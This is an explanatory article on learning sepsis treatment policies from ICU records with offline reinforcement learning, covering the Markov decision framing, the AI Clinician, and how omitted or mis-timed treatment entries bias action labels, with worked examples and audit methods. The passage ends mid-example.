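# Offline reinforcement learning from clinical records: missing treatment data, sample size and the risk of learning wrong actions

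## How a treatment policy is learned from hospital records

Offline reinforcement learning derives a rule for making repeated decisions from records of decisions people have already made. Reinforcement learning in general deals with sequences of choices whose benefits may come much later. Its best-known successes, in games and robotics, came from programs that learned by trial and error, whereas an offline algorithm learns only from a fixed set of past records. This approach is appealing in medicine because hospitals keep detailed records of treatments and patient outcomes, and nobody would let a partly trained program experiment on patients.

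Researchers have studied sepsis care in intensive care units (ICUs) more than any other case. Zhao (2026) writes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that it is a recurring benchmark because doctors treat sepsis step by step, the stakes are high, and large sets of records are available.

### Sepsis and the decision at the bedside

The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Sepsis* (2024) describes sepsis as a life-threatening condition in which the immune system reacts to an infection so strongly that organs begin to fail. *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* estimates that there were 166 million cases and 21.4 million related deaths in 2021, nearly a third of all deaths that year.

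One danger is low blood pressure, which deprives the organs of blood. Doctors treat it mainly with intravenous fluids and with drugs called vasopressors. The fluids, mostly salt solutions, increase the volume of blood in circulation. Vasopressors, chiefly norepinephrine, raise the pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Excess fluid collects in the lungs and tissues, and too much vasopressor can cut off the blood supply to the organs it is meant to protect.

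The international guideline from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) suggests giving at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, then a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low, with an initial target of 65 mm Hg for mean arterial pressure. The panel rated the evidence for that fluid dose as low-certainty and the evidence for the order of fluid and vasopressor as very low-certainty. After this initial dose, the panel accepts either a generous or a sparing approach to further fluid and advises clinicians to reassess often. Every few hours, sometimes for days, clinicians must therefore decide again how much fluid and how much vasopressor to give the patient.

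Trials have not settled the question. In ARISE FLUIDS, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock (sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure) either to restricted fluid and an early vasopressor or to more fluid and a later vasopressor. The median patient received 1,140 ml of fluid over the first 24 hours in the first group and 2,248 ml in the second. At 90 days, the median was 76 days alive and out of hospital in both groups. Fluid on the lungs occurred in 0.6% of the early-vasopressor group and 5.0% of the other. Even with the same average result, the two approaches could have very different effects on individual patients. Peter Jones, the trial's New Zealand lead, concluded that clinicians can use either approach and fit it to the patient (Medical Research Institute of New Zealand, *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit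 from Earlier Vasopressors*). Researchers hope to learn from hospital records how to do this.

### States, actions and values

Researchers describe this problem to an algorithm as a *Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical model of a series of decisions. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) does this for sepsis in terms that most of the field shares. The *state* is a summary of the patient's condition at the moment of decision, with information such as blood pressure, blood test results and age. The *action* is the treatment chosen, here a dose band of fluid and a dose band of vasopressor. One action in one state is a *state-action pair*. The *reward* is a number that scores what happens next. In the sepsis problem it is zero at every step but the last, when it is +100 for survival and −100 for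 death. Rewarding each rise in blood pressure would give quicker feedback, but Gottesman and colleagues point out that such short-term goals may have little to do with survival.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. The *behaviour policy* is the one the doctors in the records followed, even though nobody wrote it down. The *target policy* is the new one that researchers want to assess.

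The *value* of a policy is the total reward to expect from following it. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less: a factor $\gamma$ (gamma), slightly below 1, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. For a policy $\pi$ and a stay that ends at step $T$,

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over patients whose doctors follow $\pi$.

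Because only the last reward differs from zero, this value is close to a rescaled survival rate. Gottesman and colleagues show the conversion for their own patients, 21% of whom died. The average final reward is 0.79 × 100 − 0.21 × 100 = 58, and with $\gamma$ at 0.95 and an average of 13 steps, discounting reduces it to about 30. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the same death rate gives about 51, so a value is hard to interpret without the discount factor.

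Under the *Markov assumption*, what happens next depends only on the patient's present state and the action taken. The state must therefore include everything in the patient's history that affects what happens next. Suppose two patients have the same blood pressure and blood results, but one has already had six litres of fluid and the other none. Unless the state includes the total fluid given, the model treats them as the same patient.

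In return, the assumption makes it possible to compute values one step at a time. Write $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The Bellman equation ties this number to the same quantity one step later:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s') + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the patient moves to state $s'$, and $R(s')$ is the reward for arriving there. The value of a treatment now is the reward for the next state plus the slightly discounted value of continuing from there, averaged over all the states the patient might move to.

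An invented patient given some treatment has a 10% chance of dying in the next step, a 30% chance of leaving alive, and a 60% chance of moving to a state worth 50. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the treatment is worth −10 + 30 + 0.6 × 0.99 × 50, or 49.7. The 50 is calculated with the same equation, applied one step later. An algorithm can therefore start with rough guesses for every state-action pair and recompute them until they stop changing. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard result that the guesses converge on the true values, provided that the probabilities in the equation are correct.

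Finding the best policy takes one change. Instead of averaging over the actions that $\pi$ would choose in the next state, the algorithm takes the highest-valued one:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')\right]$$

The best policy then picks the action with the highest $Q^{*}$ in each state. This choice is correct if $T$ is known exactly. If $T$ is estimated, an action can have the highest calculated value because of an estimation error just as easily as because it is really better.

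### From the patient's chart to a row of data

Hospital databases contain time-stamped entries at irregular intervals, such as a heart rate at 08:10, a bag of saline at 11:00 and a blood result at 13:25, rather than the states and actions that reinforcement learning needs. Researchers usually start by dividing the stay into equal windows. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, write the boundaries as $t_k = t_0 + k\Delta t$, where $t_0$ is the start of the record and $\Delta t$ is the length of a window. Nearly all the earlier sepsis studies they list set $\Delta t$ to 4 hours, following a 2018 system called the AI Clinician. The record usually runs from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, which gives at most 18 steps per patient. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*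 (2026) notes that researchers have consistently reused both the data and this definition of the problem. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) packages the problem as a simulated environment for testing new algorithms.

For example, an invented patient's chart covers 08:00 to 16:00 and is split into two time windows at noon. The conversion should produce one row of data containing the state before noon, the treatment given after noon, the reward, and the state that followed.

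1. Average the repeated readings from 08:00 to 12:00, so that arterial pressures of 58, 61 and 64 become 61, and add up running quantities such as urine. If a measurement is missing, carry the last one forward for a limited time, then fill any remaining gap from similar patients.
2. Turn the resulting list of numbers (48 of them in the AI Clinician) into a state. A clustering algorithm has already sorted all the windows in the training data into 750 groups of similar patients, and this window goes to the nearest group, say number 412.
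3. Total the fluid from 12:00 to 16:00. A steady 600 ml infusion of saline that ran from 11:00 to 14:00 straddles the boundary. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) divides such infusions by duration, which puts 200 ml before noon and 400 ml after. Fluids that expand the blood volume more than ordinary saline count for more: 100 ml of 25% albumin enters as 500 ml.
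4. Take the highest vasopressor dose in the same four hours, after converting other drugs to the equivalent dose of norepinephrine. If the rate went from 0.05 to 0.12 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the dose is 0.12.
5. Look up the band for each dose. Five fluid bands and five vasopressor bands make 25 possible actions.
6. Enter a reward of 0, because the stay goes on, and find the group for the measurements from 12:00 to 16:00, say number 377.

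Dose bands differ between studies. The AI Clinician used the first band for no treatment and divided the remaining doses into quarters, while Sun and Tang chose boundaries for clinical reasons.

| Band | Fluid in 4 h, AI Clinician (ml) | Fluid in 4 h, Sun and Tang (ml) | Vasopressor, AI Clinician (µg/kg/min) | Vasopressor, Sun and Tang (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | under 500 | up to 0.08 | under 0.08 |
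| 3 | 50–180 | 500–1,000 | 0.08–0.22 | 0.08–0.20 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 1,000–2,000 | 0.22–0.45 | 0.20–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | 2,000 or more | over 0.45 | 0.45 or more |

With the AI Clinician's bands, the finished row for this patient is:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | fluid band 4, vasopressor band 3 | 0 | 377 |

Her 400 ml of fluid falls in the second-highest band of one scheme and the lowest non-zero band of the other. The next row starts from state 377, and the last row of her stay carries the reward of +100 or −100. The entry in the action column is called the *action label*. The steps above derive it from her chart, so it may not match the treatment she received.

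Seemingly routine choices, such as how to group patients, change the resulting policy. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups, learned a policy, and then repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement with the original fell to 14%. Picking at random among 25 actions would give 4% agreement.

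### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, introduced the system that set this pattern. They trained it on 17,083 sepsis admissions from MIMIC-III, an openly accessible database of intensive care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. The admissions averaged about 14 steps each, for a total of roughly a quarter of a million rows. They tested the system on a separate set of 79,073 admissions to 128 other American ICUs.

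Using 80% of the Boston admissions, the team counted how often each action in each state led to each next state, and turned the counts into the probabilities $T$ in the equations above. They discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which confined the system to treatments that clinicians had used with some regularity. They then found the best policy by policy iteration, which computes $Q$ for the current policy, switches every state to its highest-valued action, and repeats until nothing changes. The team built 500 such models from different selections of the data. They scored each on the remaining 20% by importance sampling, which reweights past patients to imitate a new policy, and kept the model whose score had the highest lower bound on its 95% confidence interval.

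On the test hospitals, the median estimate was 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the doctors' own practice, on the scale from −100 to +100. The policy's estimate is near the maximum, because discounting would reduce the reward of 100 for survival to about 87 even if every patient survived a stay of 14 steps. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's choices. On average, the policy used less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors did. Patients in the test data received a vasopressor 17% of the time, and the policy would have given one 30% of the time. The ARISE FLUIDS trial later tested a fixed strategy that also favoured vasopressors for all patients, and Peake and colleagues found no gain in days alive and out of hospital. The trial did not test a policy that varies the dose with the patient's state.

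No doctor had treated anyone on the system's advice, so both results are inferences from old records, and critics soon disputed them. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the work was a proof of concept, nowhere near ready to direct drug doses. They conceded that 4-hour intervals were quite coarse, and called them an initial trade-off between the data available and the ability to follow sudden changes. They defended using 90-day survival as the reward, arguing that treatments which improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term have sometimes worsened survival.

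The approach has since spread to ventilation, chemotherapy and insulin dosing. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 and found that 43 used records resampled to regular time steps and only three had evaluated their models in a prospective human trial. Recent work on sepsis, such as *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), uses language models as the source of the policy.

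### Learning without trying

In *online* learning, the algorithm acts, observes the result, updates its estimates and acts again. In *offline* learning, as Levine and colleagues define it, the algorithm trains on a fixed dataset collected under some behaviour policy. Offline learning is practically the only option for patients because, as Frost and colleagues put it, letting an algorithm explore would expose people to risks that nobody could justify outside a formal trial. But without exploration, the algorithm cannot correct its errors in the usual way, by trying an action and observing the result.

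Suppose that in one severe state, doctors withheld vasopressors from only six patients, and all six survived. The patients may have been lucky, or the doctors may have seen at the bedside that they were recovering. Either way, a learner using these records would overestimate the value of "no vasopressor". An online learner would act on that estimate and harm patients, but their poor outcomes would then lower the estimate. An offline learner gets no outcomes from new patients to correct the estimate, so the error stays in its policy.

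*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says that offline learning lacks a corrective feedback loop. An online learner corrects overestimates by acting on them, and underestimates by occasionally trying options that look poor. An offline learner can do neither. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that online learning can be unsafe because it explores, while offline learning can be unsafe because it cannot check its extrapolations.

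An algorithm that only imitates the doctors avoids the danger, but it can hardly do better than they do. To improve on their practice, a policy must depart from it, and the further it departs, the fewer patients in the records were treated that way. A larger database helps little if the doctors in it almost never chose the treatment in question.

Whether a policy learned this way can be trusted therefore depends on three things. The first is whether the action labels are right, meaning that each patient received the recorded treatment at the recorded time. The second is whether there are enough records of each action in each state to distinguish a good treatment from one whose patients did well by chance. The third is whether the estimate of what the policy would achieve is reliable, given that no doctor has yet followed it.

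## When the record omits a treatment the patient received

Suppose a nurse starts the vasopressor norepinephrine in the emergency department, the patient moves to the ICU an hour later, and nobody copies the infusion into the ICU's system. This is a *missing intervention record*, because the patient received a treatment that the data do not contain. Researchers who convert the chart into rows find no vasopressor in that window and assign it the lowest band, "no treatment". This is a *misclassification*, an action label that differs from the treatment given. The patient's survival or death then counts as evidence about withholding the drug.

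### Why a missing treatment looks like a decision

Data can lack a state, an action or a reward, but researchers are much more likely to notice a missing state or reward than a missing action. Every living patient has a heart rate, so an empty heart-rate field means that nobody recorded it. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes 200,859 stays in the ICUs of 208 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) publishes for research. Bedside monitors supplied a heart rate for 96% of the patients, so the gap for the other 4% is easy to see. Missing outcomes are just as visible, because the field for survival to hospital discharge reads "unknown" for 1,751 stays, or 0.87%.

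An empty treatment field is usually correct, because most patients are not on a vasopressor most of the time. In the AI Clinician's test data, 83% of windows have no recorded vasopressor. Doctors may have given the drug in some of these windows without anyone entering it, and the data would look the same as if they had withheld it. A search for missing values won't find these omissions, because the conversion has already put a zero in the field.

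Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, derived a steroid dosing policy from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III from the same Boston hospital, and tested it on eICU. They filled gaps in the measurements and dropped patients who lacked more than 30% of the study variables. The doses needed no filling in, because the lowest dose category is 0 mg and they presumably treated a day without a steroid entry as a decision to give none. On the first ICU day, 62.8% of the MIMIC-IV patients and 46.5% of the eICU patients had a recorded steroid. The eICU percentage may be lower because doctors there gave steroids less often or because staff recorded them less often, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

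Statisticians classify gaps by their cause. Wang (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Missing Data and Composite Outcomes in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definitions:

- Data are *missing completely at random* if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the patient.
- They are *missing at random* if the chance depends only on facts that the data do contain, such as age.
- They are *missing not at random* if it depends on something unrecorded, as when patients with low blood pressure have fewer readings and the missing readings are the low ones.

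Nobody can tell from the data alone whether values are missing at random. Wang shows that when patients leave the data early through discharge or death, estimates of a policy's value remain accurate in large samples if this dropout is missing at random, but can be biased if it is not.

Unrecorded treatments are always missing not at random, because a record can only omit a drug that the patient received. The chance of a wrong label therefore depends on whether the patient was treated. Researchers fill in missing blood results from similar patients, but they cannot do this for treatments because they do not know which zeros are missing entries and which mean that no drug was given.

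### How treatments drop out of the data

Many sepsis patients receive their first litres of fluid before they reach the ICU. *Fluid-limiting treatment strategies among sepsis patients in the ICU* (Shahn, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) reports that MIMIC-III has records of this fluid only for admissions from 2008 to 2012. The AI Clinician's training data go back to 2001. Even in the documented years, 1,687 of the 4,091 sepsis patients who came from the emergency department (41%) had a recorded pre-ICU volume of 0 litres.

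Shahn and colleagues judged that these zeros were probably recording failures, and excluded the patients. Current guidance supports their judgement, since the recommended initial dose comes to 2.4 litres for an 80 kg patient. Of the 2,404 patients with a volume above zero, nearly a third had received more than 4 litres before the ICU. An algorithm trained on the zeros would treat two in five of all the patients as having arrived without any fluid. Excluding the patients with zeros avoids that error, but some of them may really have received nothing, and patients with complete notes may differ from the rest in how ill they were.

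Treating an order as proof of a dose is another source of error. The medication table in eICU lists orders that a pharmacist has verified, but Pollard and colleagues warn that staff did not necessarily carry them out. For hospitals without an automatic link to the pharmacy, eICU staff may type in only a selection of drugs, according to MIT's *medication* page. The table can therefore include treatments that patients never received and omit some that they did.

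MIMIC-IV keeps drug requests and administrations in separate tables. Nurses fill the administration table by scanning barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband. Some rows are marked "Not Given" or "Delayed", so counting every row as a dose gives too high a total. Researchers can also undercount doses, because those given before the barcode system was introduced were not scanned. MIT's *emar* page dates the introduction to 2011–2013, whereas *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* gives 2014–2016, with complete records expected only from 2016. A researcher who relied on the earlier dates could mistake up to three years of missing scans for evidence that patients were untreated.

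Infusions are harder to record than single doses because staff keep changing the rate. MIMIC-III combines data from two ICU systems that recorded infusions differently, according to MIT's guide to the data. In the older system, CareVue, staff entered the rate when they changed or confirmed it and separately entered the volume given, usually every hour. Neither kind of entry had both a start and an end time. In the newer system, MetaVision, each entry has a start time, an end time and a rate, and any change of rate begins a new entry.

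Suppose a nurse halves a drip from 1 to 0.5 ml per minute at 11:30 and forgets to enter the change. In CareVue, the hourly volume at noon would still reveal the error because it would be 45 ml instead of 60. MetaVision has no independent volumes, because MIT calculates them from the rates. All the ICU infusions in MIMIC-IV come from MetaVision, according to MIT's *The inputevents table*, so they have more precise times than CareVue's but can't be checked this way.

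A database pooled from many hospitals can be missing all of one hospital's infusions. Each kind of data reaches eICU through its own software link, and MIT's *eICU Collaborative Research Database* page warns that a unit without the link has no data of that kind, even for events that took place. Only 152 of the 208 hospitals have any entries in the infusion table. The other 56 also have ICUs, so it is unlikely that they gave no infusions for two years. Only 7% of all hospitals have infusion entries for at least 80% of their stays, but that figure does not measure omission, because many patients need no infusion. MIT also says it is hard to tell whether a given hospital is archiving infusions at all.

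A recorded infusion may still lack a usable dose. According to MIT's *infusionDrug* page, many hospitals export only the flow in millilitres per hour, which researchers cannot convert into a dose band without the drug's concentration. For other treatments, the record shows the start but not the end. *The Connected Intensive Care Unit Patient* found treatment records of intubation for 8,565 eICU patients, but records of both inserting and removing the tube for only 1,004. Some of the others probably died with the tube in place. For the rest, researchers must guess how long the treatment lasted.

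### Comparing the records with the bedside

To measure omission, someone has to check independently what patients received. *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* (Pham, Tachinardi and colleagues, 2026) did this for 27 ventilated children in an Indiana hospital in June 2025. A researcher read the infusion pumps and ventilators at the bedside on 110 occasions, and the team compared the readings with the nearest entries in the hospital's electronic records.

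Ventilator settings matched almost perfectly, with a median difference of zero for every setting. Infusions matched only about 31% of the time in both the orders table and the administration table. Of the 199 errors in the administration table, 175 were "missing" errors and the rest were wrong doses. For the median patient on norepinephrine or epinephrine, every comparison was wrong in both tables. A ventilation policy trained on this hospital's records would therefore have far more accurate action labels than a vasopressor policy.

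The 31% does not mean that staff failed to record 69% of treatments. Pham and colleagues counted an error as "missing" if a running drug had no entry or if an entry named a drug that was no longer running. They attribute most of the disagreement to delay. Doctors change rates by spoken order in an emergency and update the computer afterwards, while nurses often scan an infusion when it starts and again only when the bag runs out. Many treatments therefore appear in the data, but at the wrong time. The study covered only one hospital, during the daytime, and it accepted drug entries up to 24 hours from the observation, which could pair a reading with the wrong entry.

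*Integrating and Evaluating the Data Quality and Utility of Smart Pump Information* (Ni, Lingren and colleagues, 2020) reports much lower error rates. The study compared the prescribed doses of nine high-risk infusions with 10,575 administration entries and 23,397 pump records from a newborn ICU in Cincinnati. About 3% of each disagreed with the prescription. Among the common drugs, epinephrine had the highest rates, at 12.0% of administration entries and 9.7% of pump records. But this method checks only entries that exist, so it misses doses that nobody entered. The omission rate could therefore be much higher than 3%.

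Orders also don't reliably show what a patient is receiving. *Impact of Computerized Order Entry to Pharmacy Interface on Order-Infusion Pump Discrepancies* reports that 54 of 303 drug infusions (18%) and 46 of 152 intravenous fluids (30%) did not match the orders. Some of the fluids were running without any order, so even a carefully maintained table of orders would omit them.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply elsewhere. *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* reports direct observations in English hospitals. Departures from procedure or documentation rules affected 9.9% of infusions in one hospital group and 100% in another, partly because the groups had different rules. None of these studies gives an omission rate for MIMIC or eICU, but they do show that vasopressors, which sepsis policies are meant to adjust, are among the hardest drugs to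 record correctly.

### What random omission does to one decision

The effect of omission is easiest to work out for a single choice between giving a drug and not giving it. Suppose a share $p$ of patients receive the drug, and staff fail to record a fraction $q$ of these treatments, regardless of how the patients fare. Let mortality be $m_1$ with the drug and $m_0$ without it.

Everyone with the label "treated" did receive the drug, so that group has the correct mortality, $m_1$. The group with the label "untreated" is a mixture. It contains the truly untreated, who are a share $1-p$ of all patients, and the unrecorded treated, who are a share $pq$. The treated therefore make up this fraction of it:

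$$k = \frac{pq}{pq + 1 - p}$$

The mortality of the mixed group is $(1-k)m_0 + k m_1$. Subtracting it from $m_1$ gives the effect that a researcher would observe:

$$m_1 - \left[(1-k)m_0 + k m_1\right] = (1-k)(m_1 - m_0)$$

The observed effect is the true effect multiplied by $1-k$. Suppose 1,000 patients receive the drug and 200 of them die, while 1,000 go without and 300 die. The true gap in mortality is 10 percentage points. If 30% of the treatments go unrecorded, 300 treated patients, 60 of whom die, are recorded as untreated. The untreated group in the record then has 360 deaths among 1,300 patients, or 27.7%. Mortality in the recorded treated group is still 20%, so the observed gap is 7.7 points. The formula gives the same answer, with $k$ = 0.15/0.65 = 0.23.

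An omission rate of 30% is plausible. Of the 208 eICU hospitals, 56 have no infusion data. If those 56 treated as many patients on average as the others, and in the same way, the pooled records would already be missing 27% of infusions.

The damage depends heavily on how common the treatment is. This table shows what remains of a true gap of 10 points:

| Share of patients treated | 10% of treatments omitted | 30% omitted | 50% omitted |
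|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

Patients whose records omit a drug they received are counted as untreated. If few patients receive the drug, they are a small share of the untreated group and hardly affect its mortality, but if nearly everyone receives it, they can outnumber the truly untreated. This can happen in the sickest states, where doctors give vasopressors to almost everyone, even if the overall rate of vasopressor use is low.

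If unfilled orders are counted as treatments, the treated group also includes untreated patients. If a fraction $j$ of the patients labelled "treated" never received the drug, again regardless of outcome, the observed effect is $(1-j-k)$ times the true one. With $j$ at 0.1 in the example above, the gap falls to 6.7 points. Random errors of this kind make a beneficial treatment look less beneficial, but they cannot make it look harmful unless $j + k$ exceeds 1.

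### When omission reverses the ranking

That reassurance fails if omission is related to the outcome. Return to the same 2,000 patients, but suppose that 40% of the treated survivors go unrecorded and none of the treated patients who die do. This might happen if patients who recovered after a brief infusion left the unit before anyone completed the chart, while staff reviewed the chart of every patient who died. The 320 unrecorded survivors join the untreated group:

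| | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly treated | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% |
| Truly untreated | 1,000 | 300 | 30.0% |
| Labelled treated | 680 | 200 | 29.4% |
| Labelled untreated | 1,320 | 300 | 22.7% |

A drug that prevents a third of deaths now appears to raise mortality by nearly 7 percentage points, although the number of missing entries is almost the same as in the random example (320 instead of 300). If the record omitted the treatment for a quarter of the treated survivors, both groups would appear to have 25% mortality.

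The bias can also make a treatment look better than it is. In a cardiac arrest, staff may be too busy to chart the drugs they give, and the patient may die soon afterwards. If the record omits the treatment for 40% of treated patients who die and for none who survive, mortality appears to be 13.0% for the treated and 35.2% for the untreated, so the true 10-point benefit looks like 22 points. A researcher would need to know why entries are missing, as well as how many, to predict the direction of the error.

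This kind of omission also undermines attempts at statistical correction. *Learning from the Unseen* (Bian, Zhou and Cui, 2026) proposes a method that allows the error rate to vary with the patient's severity. But the method assumes that, among patients in the same state who received the same treatment, the recorded label is unrelated to the outcome, which is clearly false in the example above.

With more than two possible actions, even omissions unrelated to the outcome can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose 1,000 patients receive no drug, 1,000 receive a low dose and 1,000 receive a high dose, and their mortality is 28%, 25% and 40% respectively. If half the high-dose patients are recorded as low-dose, perhaps because staff recorded only one of two bags, mortality in the recorded low-dose group rises to 30%, and the low dose appears worse than no drug.

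| Dose | True mortality | Mortality by recorded label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 28% |
| Low | 25% | 30% |
| High | 40% | 40% |

The low-dose group now contains 1,500 patients and 450 deaths. The best option looks worse than no treatment, so an algorithm that picks the option with the highest value would withhold the drug. Mislabelling only a quarter of the high-dose patients would make the best option and no treatment look equal.

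The AI Clinician's fluid bands are narrow enough that one missing entry can put a patient in the wrong band. A patient who receives 900 ml in four hours belongs in the top band, but if the data omit one 500 ml bag, she is placed in the band below. High-dose patients may die more often because they were sicker to begin with, which is a separate problem of confounding, but the mislabelling still moves some of their deaths into a lower-dose group.

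### How a wrong label spreads through a sequence

An algorithm uses each action label several times, first to estimate the transition probabilities $T$. Suppose that in a state of low blood pressure, 60% of patients on a vasopressor recover their pressure by the next window, compared with 20% of those without. If doctors treat half the patients and the record omits 30% of treatments at random, patients labeled "untreated" will recover 29% of the time (0.77 × 20% + 0.23 × 60%). The algorithm therefore overestimates recovery without the drug, because it counts some recoveries that the drug caused as untreated.

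The error grows when the algorithm combines these probabilities over several windows. If a policy withholds the drug for three windows, and patients who do not recover stay in the same state, their true chance of recovering by the end is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The estimated probabilities give 65%. The 9-point error in one window becomes a 16-point error over three, and the Bellman equation propagates it to every earlier state from which a patient might reach this one.

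An omitted treatment can also make the patient's recorded state wrong. Zhang and colleagues, for example, include the total volume of intravenous fluid in their 17 state variables. With a state like this, a missing litre of saline makes both the action label and the description of the patient wrong. If the state contains a running total since admission, the description stays wrong until the patient leaves, and the algorithm groups her with patients who really had less fluid.

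Omission also distorts the estimated behaviour policy. In the example where doctors treat 50% of patients, the records show only 35% being treated. Importance sampling would use these wrong probabilities to reweight past patients, and it would count some treated patients as examples of a policy that withholds treatment. Bian and colleagues conclude that using recorded actions instead of true ones will generally bias estimates of a policy's value.

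The worst case is a state in which doctors always treat. Suppose all 1,000 patients in a severe state receive a vasopressor and staff fail to record 5% of the treatments. The data now contain 50 examples of withholding the drug, although no doctor ever withheld it. Those 50 patients did receive the drug, so on average they do as well as the other 950. In the formula, $p$ is 1, so $k$ is also 1 and the observed effect is zero. By chance, the "untreated" group will look better in roughly half of all such states. In those states, an algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimated value would recommend withholding a vasopressor that every patient received. The AI Clinician's rule against rare transitions would not reliably prevent this, because 50 false examples can easily include transitions that occur five times or more.

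### Auditing the treatment record

The easiest audit is to count how many patients have any entry for the treatment, by hospital, unit and year. This reveals missing software links and undocumented periods. *Association of body temperature and mortality in critically ill patients* used a similar filter, keeping only the eICU hospitals whose fluid records were at least 95% complete. For vasopressors, the count is more informative when limited to patients who would almost certainly need one, such as those whose blood pressure stayed very low for hours. A hospital with no vasopressor entries for such patients is probably not recording the drugs. But the count cannot detect a single missing bag in a hospital that records most of its treatments.

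Comparing tables can reveal some omitted treatments. The fluid-balance table in eICU includes volumes under general headings such as "continuous infusion meds", and 76% of hospitals have entries in this table for at least 80% of their stays. A patient with an infusion volume there but no entry in the infusion table received something that the data do not name. The comparison misses any treatment absent from both tables, which may well include drugs given on a spoken order during an emergency.

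Timestamps help measure charting delays. Each infusion entry in MIMIC-IV records when the infusion started and when staff entered or validated the entry. A long interval between the two suggests that staff charted the infusion from memory, although they may also have entered it promptly and validated it late. Timestamps cannot reveal treatments that were never charted.

A team can also look for improvements without a recorded cause, such as a blood pressure that jumps by 20 mm Hg in a patient with no vasopressor entry. These cases are worth checking against the chart, but they don't prove that a treatment went unrecorded, because the patient may have been recovering or a sensor may have slipped. Relabeling patients as treated simply because they improved would be a mistake, since it would make the treatment look beneficial even if it had no effect.

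Pump logs are much stronger evidence. *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* calls them the "source of truth" for what a patient is receiving, but notes that their timestamps are hard to align with the rest of the record. The logs can reveal unrecorded infusions and wrong rates. But when Ni and colleagues tried to link pump records to patients, 29% of the 2014 records and 34% of the 2016 records lacked a valid patient number or drug name. Pumps also don't log drugs that a nurse injects by hand or fluids that run in by gravity.

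Direct observation, as in the study by Pham and colleagues, catches errors in both directions and covers every route of administration, but sample size is its weakness. If observers check 100 running treatments and find 30 unrecorded, the 95% confidence interval for the omission rate extends about 9 points either way, and further if they visit the same patients repeatedly. Testing whether omission is related to the outcome requires comparing patients who died with those who survived. If 20 of the 100 treatments were given to patients who died, the interval for that group extends about 20 points either way, which is too wide to rule out the kind of imbalance that reversed the ranking above.

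A team that uses MIMIC or eICU can't go back and observe the patients, but it can calculate how much omission would overturn a result. For random omission, it can assume a value of $q$, divide the recorded treatment rate by $1-q$ to get $p$, and divide the observed effect by $1-k$. For omission related to the outcome, it can move hypothetical patients from one group to the other and recalculate the result. In the reversed example, the records show a mortality of 29.4% with the drug and 22.7% without it. If 120 of the 1,320 patients recorded as untreated (one in eleven) in fact received the drug and survived, both rates become 25% and the apparent harm disappears.

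## When a treatment is attached to the wrong moment

A chart can list every treatment with the right dose at the right time and still yield wrong action labels. This happens when researchers divide the chart into equal time windows and summarise each one, losing the order of events within it. If a doctor starts a drug for low blood pressure and the drug raises the pressure within the same window, the average combines the readings from before and after treatment, and the resulting row doesn't show which came first.

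### A correct chart and a misleading row

Take an invented patient with septic shock, whose nurse charts everything promptly:

| Time | Mean arterial pressure (mm Hg) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 04:00–08:00 | 72 on average | No vasopressor |
| 08:00 | 70 | |
| 08:30 | 54 | |
| 08:40 | | Norepinephrine started |
| 09:00 | 66 | |
| 09:30 | 74 | |
| 10:00 | 75 | |
| 10:10 | | Dose lowered |
| 10:30 | 75 | |
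| 11:00 | 76 | |
| 11:30 | 78 | |
| 12:00–16:00 | 75 on average | Lower dose continues |

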